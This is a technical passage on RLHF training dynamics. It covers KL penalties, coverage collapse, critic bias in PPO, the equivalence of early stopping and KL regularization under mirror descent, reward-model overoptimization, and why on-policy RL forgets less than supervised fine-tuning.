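A strong KL penalty would preserve coverage, but its optimum would be close to the reference model and fall short of the target reward. That shortfall is not a failure if the engineers want that optimum. The theorem is about reaching nearly the maximum reward, so it does not imply that training is slow to reach the tilted optimum for a larger β.

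For that case, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the shortfall after T exact gradient steps with a suitable learning rate. For the three-response example with a tabular policy, the limit is about 1,100/T when β = 0.5, so 100,000 steps are enough to reduce the shortfall to 0.011. When β = 0.05, the limit is about 4 × 10^20/T, which is too large to be useful. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual training may be much faster, but they are consistent with the pattern that a weak penalty sets a distant optimum that gradient training may take very long to reach. Huang and colleagues' remedy is the reference reset, which lets a strong penalty follow the policy as it improves.

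### What this leaves open for neural networks

The collapse theorem covers a constructed example in which each response has its own logit. In a neural network, all responses share the same weights, so an update that favors the runner-up also affects the best response. If the two are similar answers with slightly different wording, both may become more likely. If they use different approaches to a problem, the update could suppress the best response faster than in the theorem's example.

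Because the gradients are exact, the stall cannot come from bad luck in sampling. Real training would probably recover even more slowly from a severe collapse, because a response with a probability of 1 in 10 billion would almost never appear in a batch. Its gradient would usually be exactly zero rather than tiny.

Huang and colleagues expect the effect to persist in practice because their example is so simple. This is a reasonable guess, but their plotted runs use that tabular example rather than a language model. Their guarantees for better-behaved methods mostly assume a simplified policy that is linear in fixed features, and they treat each response as a single unit rather than a sequence of tokens.

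He, Fried and Welleck found that a language model trained with GRPO proved fewer held-out theorems than before when it had hundreds of attempts at each one. A loss of coverage would produce this kind of result, although the result does not show that the mechanism was the same. Engineers can run the same check on other tasks by drawing many responses to each prompt from both the reference model and the trained policy. If the reference model's best response is often better than the trained policy's best, training has made some good answers rare.

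### Bad responses that stop appearing

The same weighting by probability slows the removal of bad responses once they are rare. In a tabular policy, a rare response with a reward well below average loses probability at a rate proportional to the square of that probability. Its probability therefore falls roughly as 1/t after t steps, and each further halving takes about as long as all the training before it. With sampled gradients, the decline is also irregular. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in about one in 20 batches of 500 responses, and between appearances training lowers its probability only indirectly.

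*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* shows this slowdown in a two-token experiment with DistilGPT2. The researchers trained the model on the prompt "This man is a", with a toxicity classifier as the reward. PPO and RLOO both reduced the probability of a bad completion quickly at first and then hardly at all.

The researchers compared these methods with their own, RePULSe, which trains a second model to find low-reward outputs the policy might still produce, and then lowers the policy's probability of producing them. Under RePULSe, the probability of a bad completion kept falling and ended much lower than under the other methods. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward, so the extra reduction did not make typical completions worse.

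These runs had no KL penalty, so the optimum would give bad completions zero probability, and any probability they kept was a sign of incomplete optimization. This remaining probability hardly affects the usual measure, average reward. A response that scores 5 points below average and appears once in 10,000 samples lowers the average reward by only 0.0005. A policy can therefore come very close to the optimal average reward and still produce bad responses far more often than the optimum would, which matters for a system that answers billions of queries.

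Larger experiments with a KL penalty gave similar results. The researchers trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct with β = 0.2 and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with β = 2, on 20,000 prompts that included adversarial ones. They counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a very low threshold. RePULSe improved the tradeoff between average return and the frequency of bad responses, even though it made half as many policy updates. Part of this improvement may come from its different objective, which adds a term that lowers the probability of low-reward outputs.

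They chose these high values of β to train close to convergence with limited compute. At lower values, convergence took longer, and ordinary methods gained much more from four passes over the prompts than from two. RePULSe trained for two passes then performed far worse than ordinary methods trained for four. Focusing on rare failures seems most useful once the policy has learned most of what it can from its common responses.

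### Errors in the critic

PPO's estimated gradient can point in the wrong direction as well as be weak, because it depends on the critic, and a biased critic can push the policy away from the optimum. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this in models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. When they applied standard PPO, responses became much shorter soon after training started, and accuracy fell. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so it did not favor short responses.

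Yuan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the common practice of initializing the critic from the reward model. A reward model is trained to score complete responses and tends to give lower scores to unfinished ones. As a critic, it therefore predicts a higher value as the response gets longer, even when the chance of success has not changed, so each token appears to improve the outcome. These errors add up in the advantage estimate, which is inflated most for tokens near the beginning. They attribute the loss of length to this bias.

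The other part of the problem comes from λ, which controls how quickly the weight of later rewards decays in advantage estimates. With the usual λ of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.006 for a token 100 positions earlier and about 5 × 10^−23 for a token 1,000 positions earlier. An accurate critic could make up for this, since its predictions carry information about the final reward back to earlier tokens, but PPO also uses λ to compute the critic's training targets, so the critic has trouble learning what early tokens are worth. The problem should be milder in ordinary RLHF with short responses, where the weight is still 0.36 at a distance of 20 tokens.

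Yuan and colleagues made two changes. They trained the critic on responses from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning began, and they set λ to 1 for the critic while keeping it below 1 for the policy. The table gives accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
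| Standard PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic, without separate λ values | 29.4% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic and separate λ values | 41.9% |
| GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8% |

All these runs had β = 0, so a KL penalty cannot explain the failure of standard PPO. The differences are large enough that critic errors are a convincing explanation in this setting, but the comparison covers one base model and measures accuracy rather than the training objective. More training with the same critic might not have helped, because the early updates were already making the policy worse.

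Setting λ = 1 removes all bias from the policy's advantages, but the noise it adds also slows learning. With the critic at λ = 1, accuracy was 29.4 percent when the policy also used 1 and 41.9 percent when it used 0.99. GRPO avoids critic errors, but it gets no signal from the reward when all the responses to a prompt score the same.

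## Stopping early compared with penalizing KL

Stopping training before it converges usually leaves the policy closer to the reference model than the tilted optimum is. Increasing β also keeps the policy closer. The two are equivalent under one idealized training method, which differs from PPO, because every policy it produces during training is the tilted optimum for some β, and stopping sooner amounts to choosing a larger β. In the best-known comparison using PPO, runs stopped early and runs with a KL penalty reached the same gold reward at the same KL divergence but earned different proxy rewards, so they had learned different policies.

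### Runs that pass through exact optima

The idealized method is mirror descent. Each step replaces the current policy π_t with the policy that maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_t),

where η is the step size. The KL term limits the size of one step and does not involve the reference model. The expression has the same form as the KL-regularized objective, with π_t in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of β, so its maximizer is a tilt of the current policy:

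π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · r(y)).

D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, use the same kind of multiplicative update, called exponentiated gradient, to estimate the weights of a mixture. In RLHF, training starts from the reference model, so the factors from successive steps multiply, and after t steps

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(tη · r(y)).

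This is the tilted optimum for β = 1/(tη).

In the three-response example, five steps with η = 0.2 multiply the reference probabilities of A, B and C by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Normalizing gives 0.739, 0.201 and 0.061, which is the intermediate policy, with an effective β of 1. After ten steps the effective β is 0.5 and the policy is exactly the tilted optimum for β = 0.5, and an eleventh step would move the policy past that optimum. Training reaches the optimum without any penalty on distance from the reference model.

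Natural policy gradient methods make the same update when each response has its own logit. They correct the ordinary gradient for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, so the step depends on the change in the distribution rather than in the parameters. Müller and Cayci (2024) prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that, with infinitely small steps, the policy at time t is the exact optimum for a KL penalty of weight 1/t toward the starting policy.

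For a single choice among responses, the proof is short. The log-probability of each response changes at the rate r(y) − average reward. The average is the same for every response, so after time t

log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)) = t · r(y) − a constant.

This is the straight line that characterizes a tilted optimum, with slope t.

The theorem also covers sequences of choices with discounted rewards, which is closer to how a language model chooses tokens. In that setting, the equivalence is exact only for infinitely small steps, because the value of an early choice depends on later choices, which change during training. The theorem also requires exact advantages and a separate probability for every choice in every situation, and a neural network trained on samples has neither.

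Müller and Cayci also show that the reward lost to a KL penalty shrinks exponentially as 1/β grows. In the example, the average reward is 0.19 below the maximum at an effective β of 0.25 and 0.003 below it at 0.125. Stopping a little earlier or later can therefore change the reward a lot.

### Adding a penalty to the objective

If the objective already contains a KL penalty, stopping early adds to its effect. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, derive the natural gradient step for an objective with an entropy bonus. Replacing that bonus with a KL penalty toward the reference model gives

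π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · r(y)).

Each step partly returns the policy to the reference model and then tilts it by the reward. This is the update that He, Qu and colleagues derived for two KL penalties, with their α equal to ηβ, so the log ratios again lie on a straight line with slope (1/β) · (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t) after t steps. The effective β is one divided by the slope:

effective β = β / (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t).

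When ηβ is below 1, the denominator is less than 1, so a stopped run has a higher effective β than its nominal β.

The table shows both kinds of run in the three-response example, with η = 0.2. The penalized run uses β = 0.5, and both shortfalls are measured on the objective with that β.

| Steps | Effective β, no penalty | Shortfall, no penalty | Effective β, with penalty | Shortfall, with penalty |
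|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.264 | – | 0.264 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.114 | 1.22 | 0.144 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.399 | 0.57 | 0.009 |

The run without a penalty reaches the optimum sooner, but it has to be stopped at the right step. By step 20, it scores worse on the objective than the untrained model. The penalized run is slower, but it doesn't have to be stopped at a particular step because further training only brings it closer to the optimum.

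Cen and colleagues prove that the distance from the optimum, measured in log-probabilities, is multiplied by about 1 − ηβ at each step. With ηβ = 0.1, the distance halves about every seven steps. With a penalty ten times weaker, it takes 69 steps to halve. At ηβ = 1, a single step reaches the optimum.

The nominal β has little effect in short runs, because the formula reduces to roughly 1/(tη) when tηβ is small. Five steps in the example give an effective β of 1.00 with no penalty, 1.02 with β = 0.05 and 1.22 with β = 0.5. Raising β from 0 to 0.05 would barely change the final policy, because the length of the run determines how far it has moved. Something similar may happen in real runs that combine a small β with few updates, although the formula applies only to this idealized method.

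### Ordinary gradients follow a different path

The equivalence depends on every response's logit changing in proportion to its reward. An ordinary gradient on the logits also multiplies each change by the response's current probability. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, this weighting can cause coverage collapse, but it matters for stopped runs even when coverage does not collapse.

At the start of the three-response example, B's logit rises about 4.2 times as fast as C's, although C has twice the reward. Under a natural gradient, C's logit would rise about 2.1 times as fast as B's.

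Clipping leads to another path. If PPO takes enough gradient steps on each batch to bring both B and C to the upper clipping limit, both become 1.2 times as likely with each batch, regardless of their rewards. The table compares the three paths without a KL penalty, each stopped when the average reward reaches 0.322. The last column again uses β = 0.5.

| Path | A | B | C | Log ratio, B | Log ratio, C | KL from reference | Shortfall |
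|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.124 | 0.114 |
| Every update at the clipping limit | 0.707 | 0.263 | 0.029 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.144 | 0.124 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.697 | 0.284 | 0.019 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.161 | 0.132 |

At the same reward, the policy trained with the ordinary gradient produces the best response less than a third as often as the one trained with the natural gradient, and it is about 30 percent farther from the reference model. Its log ratio is higher for B than for C, which is impossible for a tilted optimum with any positive β, so no effective β describes this early-stopped policy. With η = 0.2, the ordinary gradient also needs about 26 steps to reach that reward, compared with five for the natural gradient.

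In this example, the difference matters only if training stops early. With the KL penalty in the objective and enough training, following the ordinary gradient also leads to the tilted optimum.

PPO somewhat resembles mirror descent. Cen and colleagues describe PPO as a generalization of natural gradient methods. Hsu and colleagues explain that the version closely matching mirror descent is the one that penalizes KL(π‖π_old), the distance from the sampling policy. That version has convergence guarantees in some settings, but they do not carry over to clipping. With a single gradient step per batch, standard PPO follows the ordinary gradient, apart from Adam's rescaling.

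A neural network uses the same weights for all responses, so the path could be closer to or farther from the natural gradient than the table suggests. The straight-line test can settle this for a particular run. The run has an effective β only if the slopes match across prompts.

### The comparison by Gao and colleagues

The best-known experiment on this question is from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models from the GPT-3 series to test how far PPO can optimize a learned reward before the results get worse. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, set aside a tenth for validation, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest. They then used PPO to optimize a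 policy against the proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

In the experiment on the KL penalty, the researchers varied only the penalty's weight, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. When they plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves for different weights overlapped. A penalty made a run level off at a smaller divergence but did not increase the gold reward at any given divergence. They concluded that the penalty's effect on the gold score was "akin to early stopping".

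The proxy reward behaved differently. At the same KL divergence, penalized runs earned more of it than unpenalized ones.

This second result shows that the stopped policies were not tilted optima for the proxy reward. A tilted optimum has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence, yet the penalized runs reached higher proxy reward than the stopped ones at the same KL divergence. Some of the KL divergence from PPO without a penalty must therefore have come from changes that raised the proxy reward very little.

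The three-response example shows the same pattern. An unpenalized run with the ordinary gradient has an average reward of 0.294 when its divergence reaches 0.124 nats. A run with β = 1 that trains to convergence ends at the same divergence with an average reward of 0.322. The penalized run's reward is higher because the run has had time to move probability from B to C.

The example can also reproduce the overlap in gold reward. Suppose C's gold reward is about 1.33, but the reward model scores it as 2. Both policies then have a gold reward of 0.28. The converged policy still has a higher proxy reward, but only because C's score is inflated. The results of Gao and colleagues could have a similar explanation, with reward-model error replacing some of the real improvement, although they did not test this.

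They preferred to train without the penalty because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, and they set its weight to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. Their main curves of gold reward against KL divergence therefore show policies at successive points in unpenalized training, rather than optima for different values of β. In a footnote, they still apply the Bayesian interpretation of Korbak and colleagues to these policies, arguing that varying the penalty and varying the KL divergence are equivalent in their setting. The equivalence holds for the gold score, but the proxy rewards differ, so the policies themselves are not Bayesian posteriors in that sense.

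Without a penalty, KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This doesn't show which path the runs took, because a policy moving at a steady speed along almost any path will show the same pattern at first. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the parameters move.

### How much the comparison supports

Gao and colleagues, who mostly used default PPO settings, warned that their result on the KL penalty could be "particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". In an online discussion of the paper, one of them said that the overlap had also appeared in other environments but not with some other settings, and expressed less confidence in this result than in the rest of the paper.

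Readers in that discussion asked whether anyone had quantified the equivalence, and how far apart a stopped policy and a penalized one were when both were the same distance from the reference model. The researcher claimed only that the gold curves overlapped, and had no data at hand on the distance between the policies. Measuring that distance would be a much stricter test than comparing average scores. Two policies can each be 10 nats from the reference model and still give very different answers.

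Another reader objected that the equivalence should fail when the proxy is good enough. If the proxy reward matched the gold reward exactly, more proxy reward at the same KL divergence would mean more gold reward. This objection is correct, so the overlap must depend on the reward model's errors and cannot be a general law about KL penalties. The researcher guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same divergence, and that those extra steps exploit the reward model in some additional way that might disappear with a better reward model.

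Gao and colleagues also describe a second reason the policy stays close to its starting point, which is that PPO's objective contains an implicit penalty on KL(π_old‖π). This penalty controls how fast the policy changes, so it indirectly makes the divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly. They did not know why it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. One possible reason is that limiting each update mainly slows the policy down, whereas a penalty toward the reference model changes which policies training reaches and yields more proxy reward per nat. If much of that extra proxy reward is error, the explicit penalty will look worse.

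Hubinger and colleagues discuss these findings because they want to know whether RLHF turns a pretrained model into a conditional version of itself. They think explicit and implicit KL regularization most likely differ little in practice, as long as there is some of either. But they also point out that the higher proxy reward implies a different policy, and they do not believe that the convergence result of Korbak and colleagues formally holds for a policy kept close by early stopping. They acknowledge that comparing gold reward on ordinary prompts is weak evidence about how the model generalizes, which is their main concern. A stopped policy could match a penalized one on average but differ considerably on rare responses, as the third row of the table of paths illustrates.

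### Later evidence on penalties and stopping

Later experiments give a mixed picture, partly because they compare the usefulness of the final models rather than policies at the same KL divergence.

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, found that PPO could work without the KL penalty. They trained LLaMA 7B on instructions with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here about 0.2 percent of the model's parameters. After 100 steps, models trained without a penalty won an average of 48.2 percent of comparisons against an OpenAI model over three runs, while those trained with the standard KL penalty won 46.7 percent, also averaged over three runs. They suspect that LoRA itself restrains the policy because it leaves most of the network unchanged, but they lacked the hardware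 to test this with full training. The small number of steps could also explain why the penalty made little difference.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) obtained the opposite result with GRPO in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm's instructions and used each run's win rate during training to decide when to stop it early. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the final responses against reference answers.

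| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Early stopping only | Early stopping and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The last two columns differ by 4 to 9 percentage points in the penalty's favor. They would be about equal if early stopping did everything that a penalty does, so this is reasonable evidence that the two methods are not interchangeable in practice. The comparison favors the penalty somewhat, because the researchers tried several penalty weights and kept the best, while a run without a penalty has no weight to tune. They also did not match the runs by KL divergence, so the result does not directly contradict the overlapping curves of Gao and colleagues.

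In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues test the mirror-descent relationship more closely. They reset the reference policy after each round of training, so the next round penalizes distance from the policy at the end of the previous one. If every round reached its optimum, each would be a mirror-descent step with η = 1/β. They derive that i such rounds with weight β would give the same policy as a single run with weight β/i. For instance, five complete rounds with β = 5 would produce the intermediate policy in the three-response example, as would one complete run with β = 1.

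The test used summaries of Reddit posts, with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. For Pythia 1B, no fixed penalty weight β matched the gold score reached by resetting the reference model. The gold model scored the trained model's summary higher than the reference summary 78.1 percent of the time with resets, and 62.2 percent with a fixed reference model and a carefully tuned β.

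If all the runs had reached their tilted optima, a smaller β would have worked as well as the resets. It didn't, so at least some runs evidently stopped short. Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead training toward regions where small changes to the weights affect the reward less and where the reward model is more accurate. If their code used GRPO's usual KL estimate, whose gradient leads to a different target, that could also explain part of the difference. Resets did not always help. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two methods were practically tied, at 82.0 and 82.5 percent.

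*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes PPO runs that combined the scores of several reward models conservatively, so that an error in just one model was not enough to give a response a high score. This reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. This result is compatible with the view that a penalty works like early stopping. A penalty can hold the policy at a point before the gold reward starts to fall, and choosing the right checkpoint might have achieved the same.

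### KL targets

The adaptive β of Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues lets developers set a target KL divergence from the reference model. After each batch, the code computes the relative difference between the measured divergence and the target, clips it to ±20 percent, and changes β by a tenth of that percentage. β therefore rises or falls by at most 2 percent per batch.

In the three-response example, a KL target of 0.124 nats would bring β to 1 if training converged, and the policy would be the tilted optimum for that β. With the ordinary gradient, stopping an unpenalized run at 0.124 nats gives a different policy with a lower reward, 0.294.

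However, the controller cannot itself move the policy away from the reference model. If training is too slow to reach the target, β keeps falling and can drop to about 13 percent of its initial value after 100 batches. Slow optimization then keeps the policy close to the reference model, even though the experimenters set a target. A log of β and the KL divergence would show this. If the divergence stays below the target while β shrinks, the penalty is not what limits the policy.

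### What developers say the penalty is for

Developers' reasons for the penalty mostly concern the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues gave much the same reasons as Ziegler and colleagues had, and Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to InstructGPT's training to reduce overoptimization of the reward model.

According to Lambert, a KL penalty toward a reference policy is still the most popular form of regularization, and most RLHF implementations use one as of 2026. Huang and colleagues write that the penalty is also commonly used to stabilize training and preserve the model's existing abilities. Ackermann and colleagues note that several recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, where it can slow learning and there is no learned reward model to protect.

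These explanations make clear that developers who use the penalty want the policy to stay somewhat close to the reference model, but none of them requires it to reach the tilted optimum. A policy that stays where the reward model is accurate serves the penalty's main purpose, even if it doesn't achieve the best possible tradeoff between reward and KL divergence.

### What stopping rules measure

Early stopping can also be a deliberate safeguard. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule that stops training before further optimization of a proxy reward could reduce the true one. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, which measures how much they differ. In small simulated environments, it prevented such declines in every case. But because it has to allow for the worst case, it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending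 on the environment. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were similar.

Some rules based on KL divergence only end failing runs early and do not set the distance at which a successful run should end. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an automated search for good training settings that abandons a trial if its KL divergence grows too quickly for several steps in a row, or if its reward falls sharply or stays at zero. According to the paper, rapid growth in the divergence usually means that the policy is changing too fast between updates, which can make training unstable or trap it in a poor solution.

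Most documented choices of a final checkpoint rely on response quality instead, as with InstructGPT and Llama 2. Sun and colleagues report that AlpacaFarm used simulated win rates, and that the best results came after 20 to 80 PPO steps. The released checkpoint had trained for 20 steps. Selecting for quality affects the distance from the reference model only indirectly. If later checkpoints look worse to the raters, developers will choose an earlier one, which is usually closer to the reference model, even if the KL-regularized objective is still rising.

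## Why training on the model's own samples keeps it close

A policy can stay near the reference model even if training has no KL penalty and continues until the reward stops rising. On many tasks, more than one policy earns the maximum reward, and some are much closer to the reference model than others. Training on the policy's own samples tends to find a close one, because it reweights answers that the model already gives.

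### The nearest policy that is always correct

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made this argument for tasks where an answer is either right, with reward 1, or wrong, with reward 0. Suppose a policy π answers correctly with probability p, and someone samples its answers and throws away the wrong ones. The remaining answers follow the distribution

q(y) = π(y)/p for correct answers, and 0 for wrong ones.

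This is π conditioned on being correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it is closer to π than any other distribution that gives only correct answers. If s is such a distribution, then

KL(s‖π) = KL(s‖q) − log p.

The last term is the same for every s, and the first is zero only when s equals q. The nearest always-correct policy is therefore q, which is −log p nats away. This distance is 0.69 nats if the model succeeds half the time and 4.6 nats if it succeeds 1 percent of the time.

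They show that the policy gradient with such rewards equals p times the gradient of the log-likelihood of q. Each update is therefore a small step of supervised training on the policy's own correct answers. They conclude that policy gradient training converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting policy.

In the three-response example, suppose B and C are now correct and A is wrong. The reference model gives A probability 0.90, B 0.09 and C 0.01, so conditioning it on a correct answer produces a policy that gives B 0.9 and C 0.1. This policy is 2.30 nats from the reference model, while "always B" is 2.41 nats away and "always C" is 4.61. All three policies earn the full reward.

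The conditioned policy is also the limit of the tilted optimum as β goes to zero. The tilting factor is exp(1/β) for both correct answers, B and C, and 1 for the wrong answer, A, so B stays exactly nine times as likely as C. The optimum gives A a probability of 0.55 at β = 0.5, 0.06 at β = 0.2 and 0.0004 at β = 0.1. If the theorem held for real training, a run with no penalty would end where a completed run with a very small penalty ends.

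### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers a finite set of responses with right-or-wrong rewards. The policies must form an exponential family, as tabular policies do, and at least one of them must always be correct. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family, so training may not converge exactly to the nearest policy.

The proof also makes a more restrictive assumption, that after each round of sampling, training fits the policy to q as closely as the policy family allows. For a tabular policy, training would then be complete after a single round. PPO and GRPO instead take a few small gradient steps on each batch before sampling again.

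The paper also allows imperfect fits if their errors sum to a finite total, but this condition doesn't guarantee the same endpoint. For example, imprecise early steps could change the ratio of B to C from 9:1 to 25:1. If every later fit is exact, the total error is finite, but training still ends at 25:1 because exact fits preserve the current ratio.

The claim does hold for the natural gradient, which raises the logits of equally rewarded responses by equal amounts. Müller and Cayci prove that when several policies are optimal, following the natural gradient in infinitely small steps leads to the projection of the starting policy onto the optimal set. In the example, that projection is the 9:1 policy.

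### Concentration on answers that were likely at the start

With ordinary gradients, by contrast, B's logit at first rises nine times as fast as C's, because the two responses have the same advantage but the gradient on each logit also scales with the response's probability. The table compares a tabular policy, trained with small, exact gradient steps and no penalty, to the nearest policy of the same accuracy.

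| Accuracy | C, ordinary gradient | C, nearest policy | KL from reference, ordinary gradient | KL from reference, nearest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.019 | 0.050 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.004 | 0.099 | 2.31 | 2.22 |
| 100% (limit) | 0 | 0.100 | 2.41 | 2.30 |

C disappears even though it is as good as B, because the difference between exp(−logit) for C and for B stays constant throughout training. If the logits start as the logarithms of the probabilities, this difference is 100 − 11.1 = 88.9. C's logit can therefore rise by at most 0.12, however long training lasts, while B's can rise without limit.

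Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the same outcome for reasoning strategies in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. In their model, the policy chooses a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification, and then writes an answer. They state, without a separate proof, that training with no KL penalty leaves only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. But their main theorem is that RL preserves the base model's relative preferences among the strategies that training favors.

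Their two statements are about different objectives. The theorem keeps β positive, lets training converge, and only then lets β shrink toward zero. At any positive β, the penalty pushes B and C back toward their original ratio. When β is exactly zero, the objective is the same for every ratio of B to C, so the final ratio depends on the path of training.

The conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues comes from the optimization method, since neither claim involves a penalty. Exact fits and natural gradients preserve the answers' original proportions, while ordinary gradients shift probability toward answers that started out likely. PPO and GRPO normally use ordinary gradients, so they are more likely to concentrate probability in this way, although shared weights in a neural network could weaken or strengthen the effect.

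A very small penalty may not help within a realistic run, because its pull on C weakens as C becomes rarer. It did work in at least one small problem. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) trained a policy to choose among 100 actions, with two separate groups of actions earning the same reward. GRPO kept both groups at every positive β they tried.

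Sampling noise makes concentration worse. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO runs in a small environment with three correct tokens. Even when all three started out equally likely, chance differences in the first samples grew until one token dominated. The other two then appeared in batches too rarely to recover, though total accuracy stayed high throughout.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result, that correct responses the base model already favors are more likely to gain probability and also gain more of it. The effect is reversed among wrong responses, because training penalizes common errors most and so spreads the remaining probability more evenly over the rest.

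Evidence from a full-size model is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 math problems with GRPO for 200 steps. They sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions before and after training, and used another language model to group the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

The number of strategies would fall somewhat even if training preserved the proportions of valid strategies, because the count includes strategies that fail. In one coding problem, eight of the base model's responses used binary search, six compared pairs with nested loops and two sorted the indices. After training, all 16 used binary search. Concentration would produce this result, but the nested loops may also have been too slow to pass.

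About 13 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. A strategy with a probability of 5 percent is absent from 16 samples 44 percent of the time, so training may not have invented these strategies. But in another coding problem, 11 of the 16 trained responses used a strategy that none of the base responses had used. So a strategy rare on a particular question can still become dominant, perhaps because it worked well on other problems.

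In the example, losing C adds only 0.1 nats to the KL divergence, so a low KL divergence is poor evidence that the policy has kept its variety. Settling on one exact wording would add much more. If a million correct responses start out equally likely, always giving the same one adds 13.8 nats.

### Experiments comparing RL with supervised training

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why models forget fewer earlier skills under RL than under supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and they trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. The RL runs used right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared accuracy on the new task with performance on unrelated benchmarks.

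As accuracy on the new task improved, RL left earlier skills nearly unchanged, while supervised training made them worse. The loss was sharpest in math, where even small gains in accuracy came with a marked decline in earlier skills. RL also moved the policy less in KL divergence for the same accuracy on the new task, so a shorter run cannot fully explain the difference.

The supervised data, however, came from DeepSeek-R1 for math and GPT-4o for chemistry. Imitating a different model moves the policy farther than reinforcing its own answers, so the comparison alone does not show that RL finds the nearest solution.

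A better test used four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two trained on the policy's own samples, and two on fixed data from elsewhere. In each pair, only one method also lowered the probability of wrong answers. Both methods that used the policy's own samples reached the same accuracy as the fixed-data methods with much smaller KL divergence, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. This is good evidence that the source of the samples matters.

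Because RL on language models takes a lot of compute and is hard to run to convergence, the researchers also built a small task that they could train fully. A three-layer network took an image of a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity, so many different policies were fully correct. They then measured how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digit task, explained 96 percent of the variance in forgetting, compared with 71 percent in the language-model experiments.

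They then gave the supervised method labels drawn from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original network. The supervised method forgot less than RL did. If RL had reached that distribution, the two methods should have forgotten about equally, so this result suggests that RL ended near it rather than at it.

These correlations used KL(π_ref‖π), while the theorem is about minimizing KL(π‖π_ref). The choice makes little difference on the digit task, where KL(π‖π_ref) explained 93 percent of the variance.

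Other experiments give less support to a simple link between how far a model drifts and how much it forgets. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured drift with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples. A lightweight RL run drifted almost exactly as far as a supervised "stress" run (0.01098 versus 0.01093) but forgot much less. The experiment is small, though, and the RL run improved math accuracy only from 44.8 to 47.2 percent.

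Cheng and colleagues found that RL can also cause forgetting. After training on math, Gemma-3-12B-IT got worse on 10 of 14 benchmarks outside math, and Qwen3-14B-Base got worse on 6. Supervised training made Gemma worse on all 14 and Qwen worse on 10, often by much more. But the learning rate for supervised training was 50 times higher, and several scores fell to exactly zero, which may mean the models stopped answering in the required format. The comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues is fairer because the two methods used overlapping ranges of learning rates.

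### A limit on each step does not limit the total

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, prove a bound on how far one update can move a policy. They treat the update as fitting the policy to a reward-tilted target. For a small enough update,

KL(new policy‖current policy) ≤ about KL(target‖current policy).

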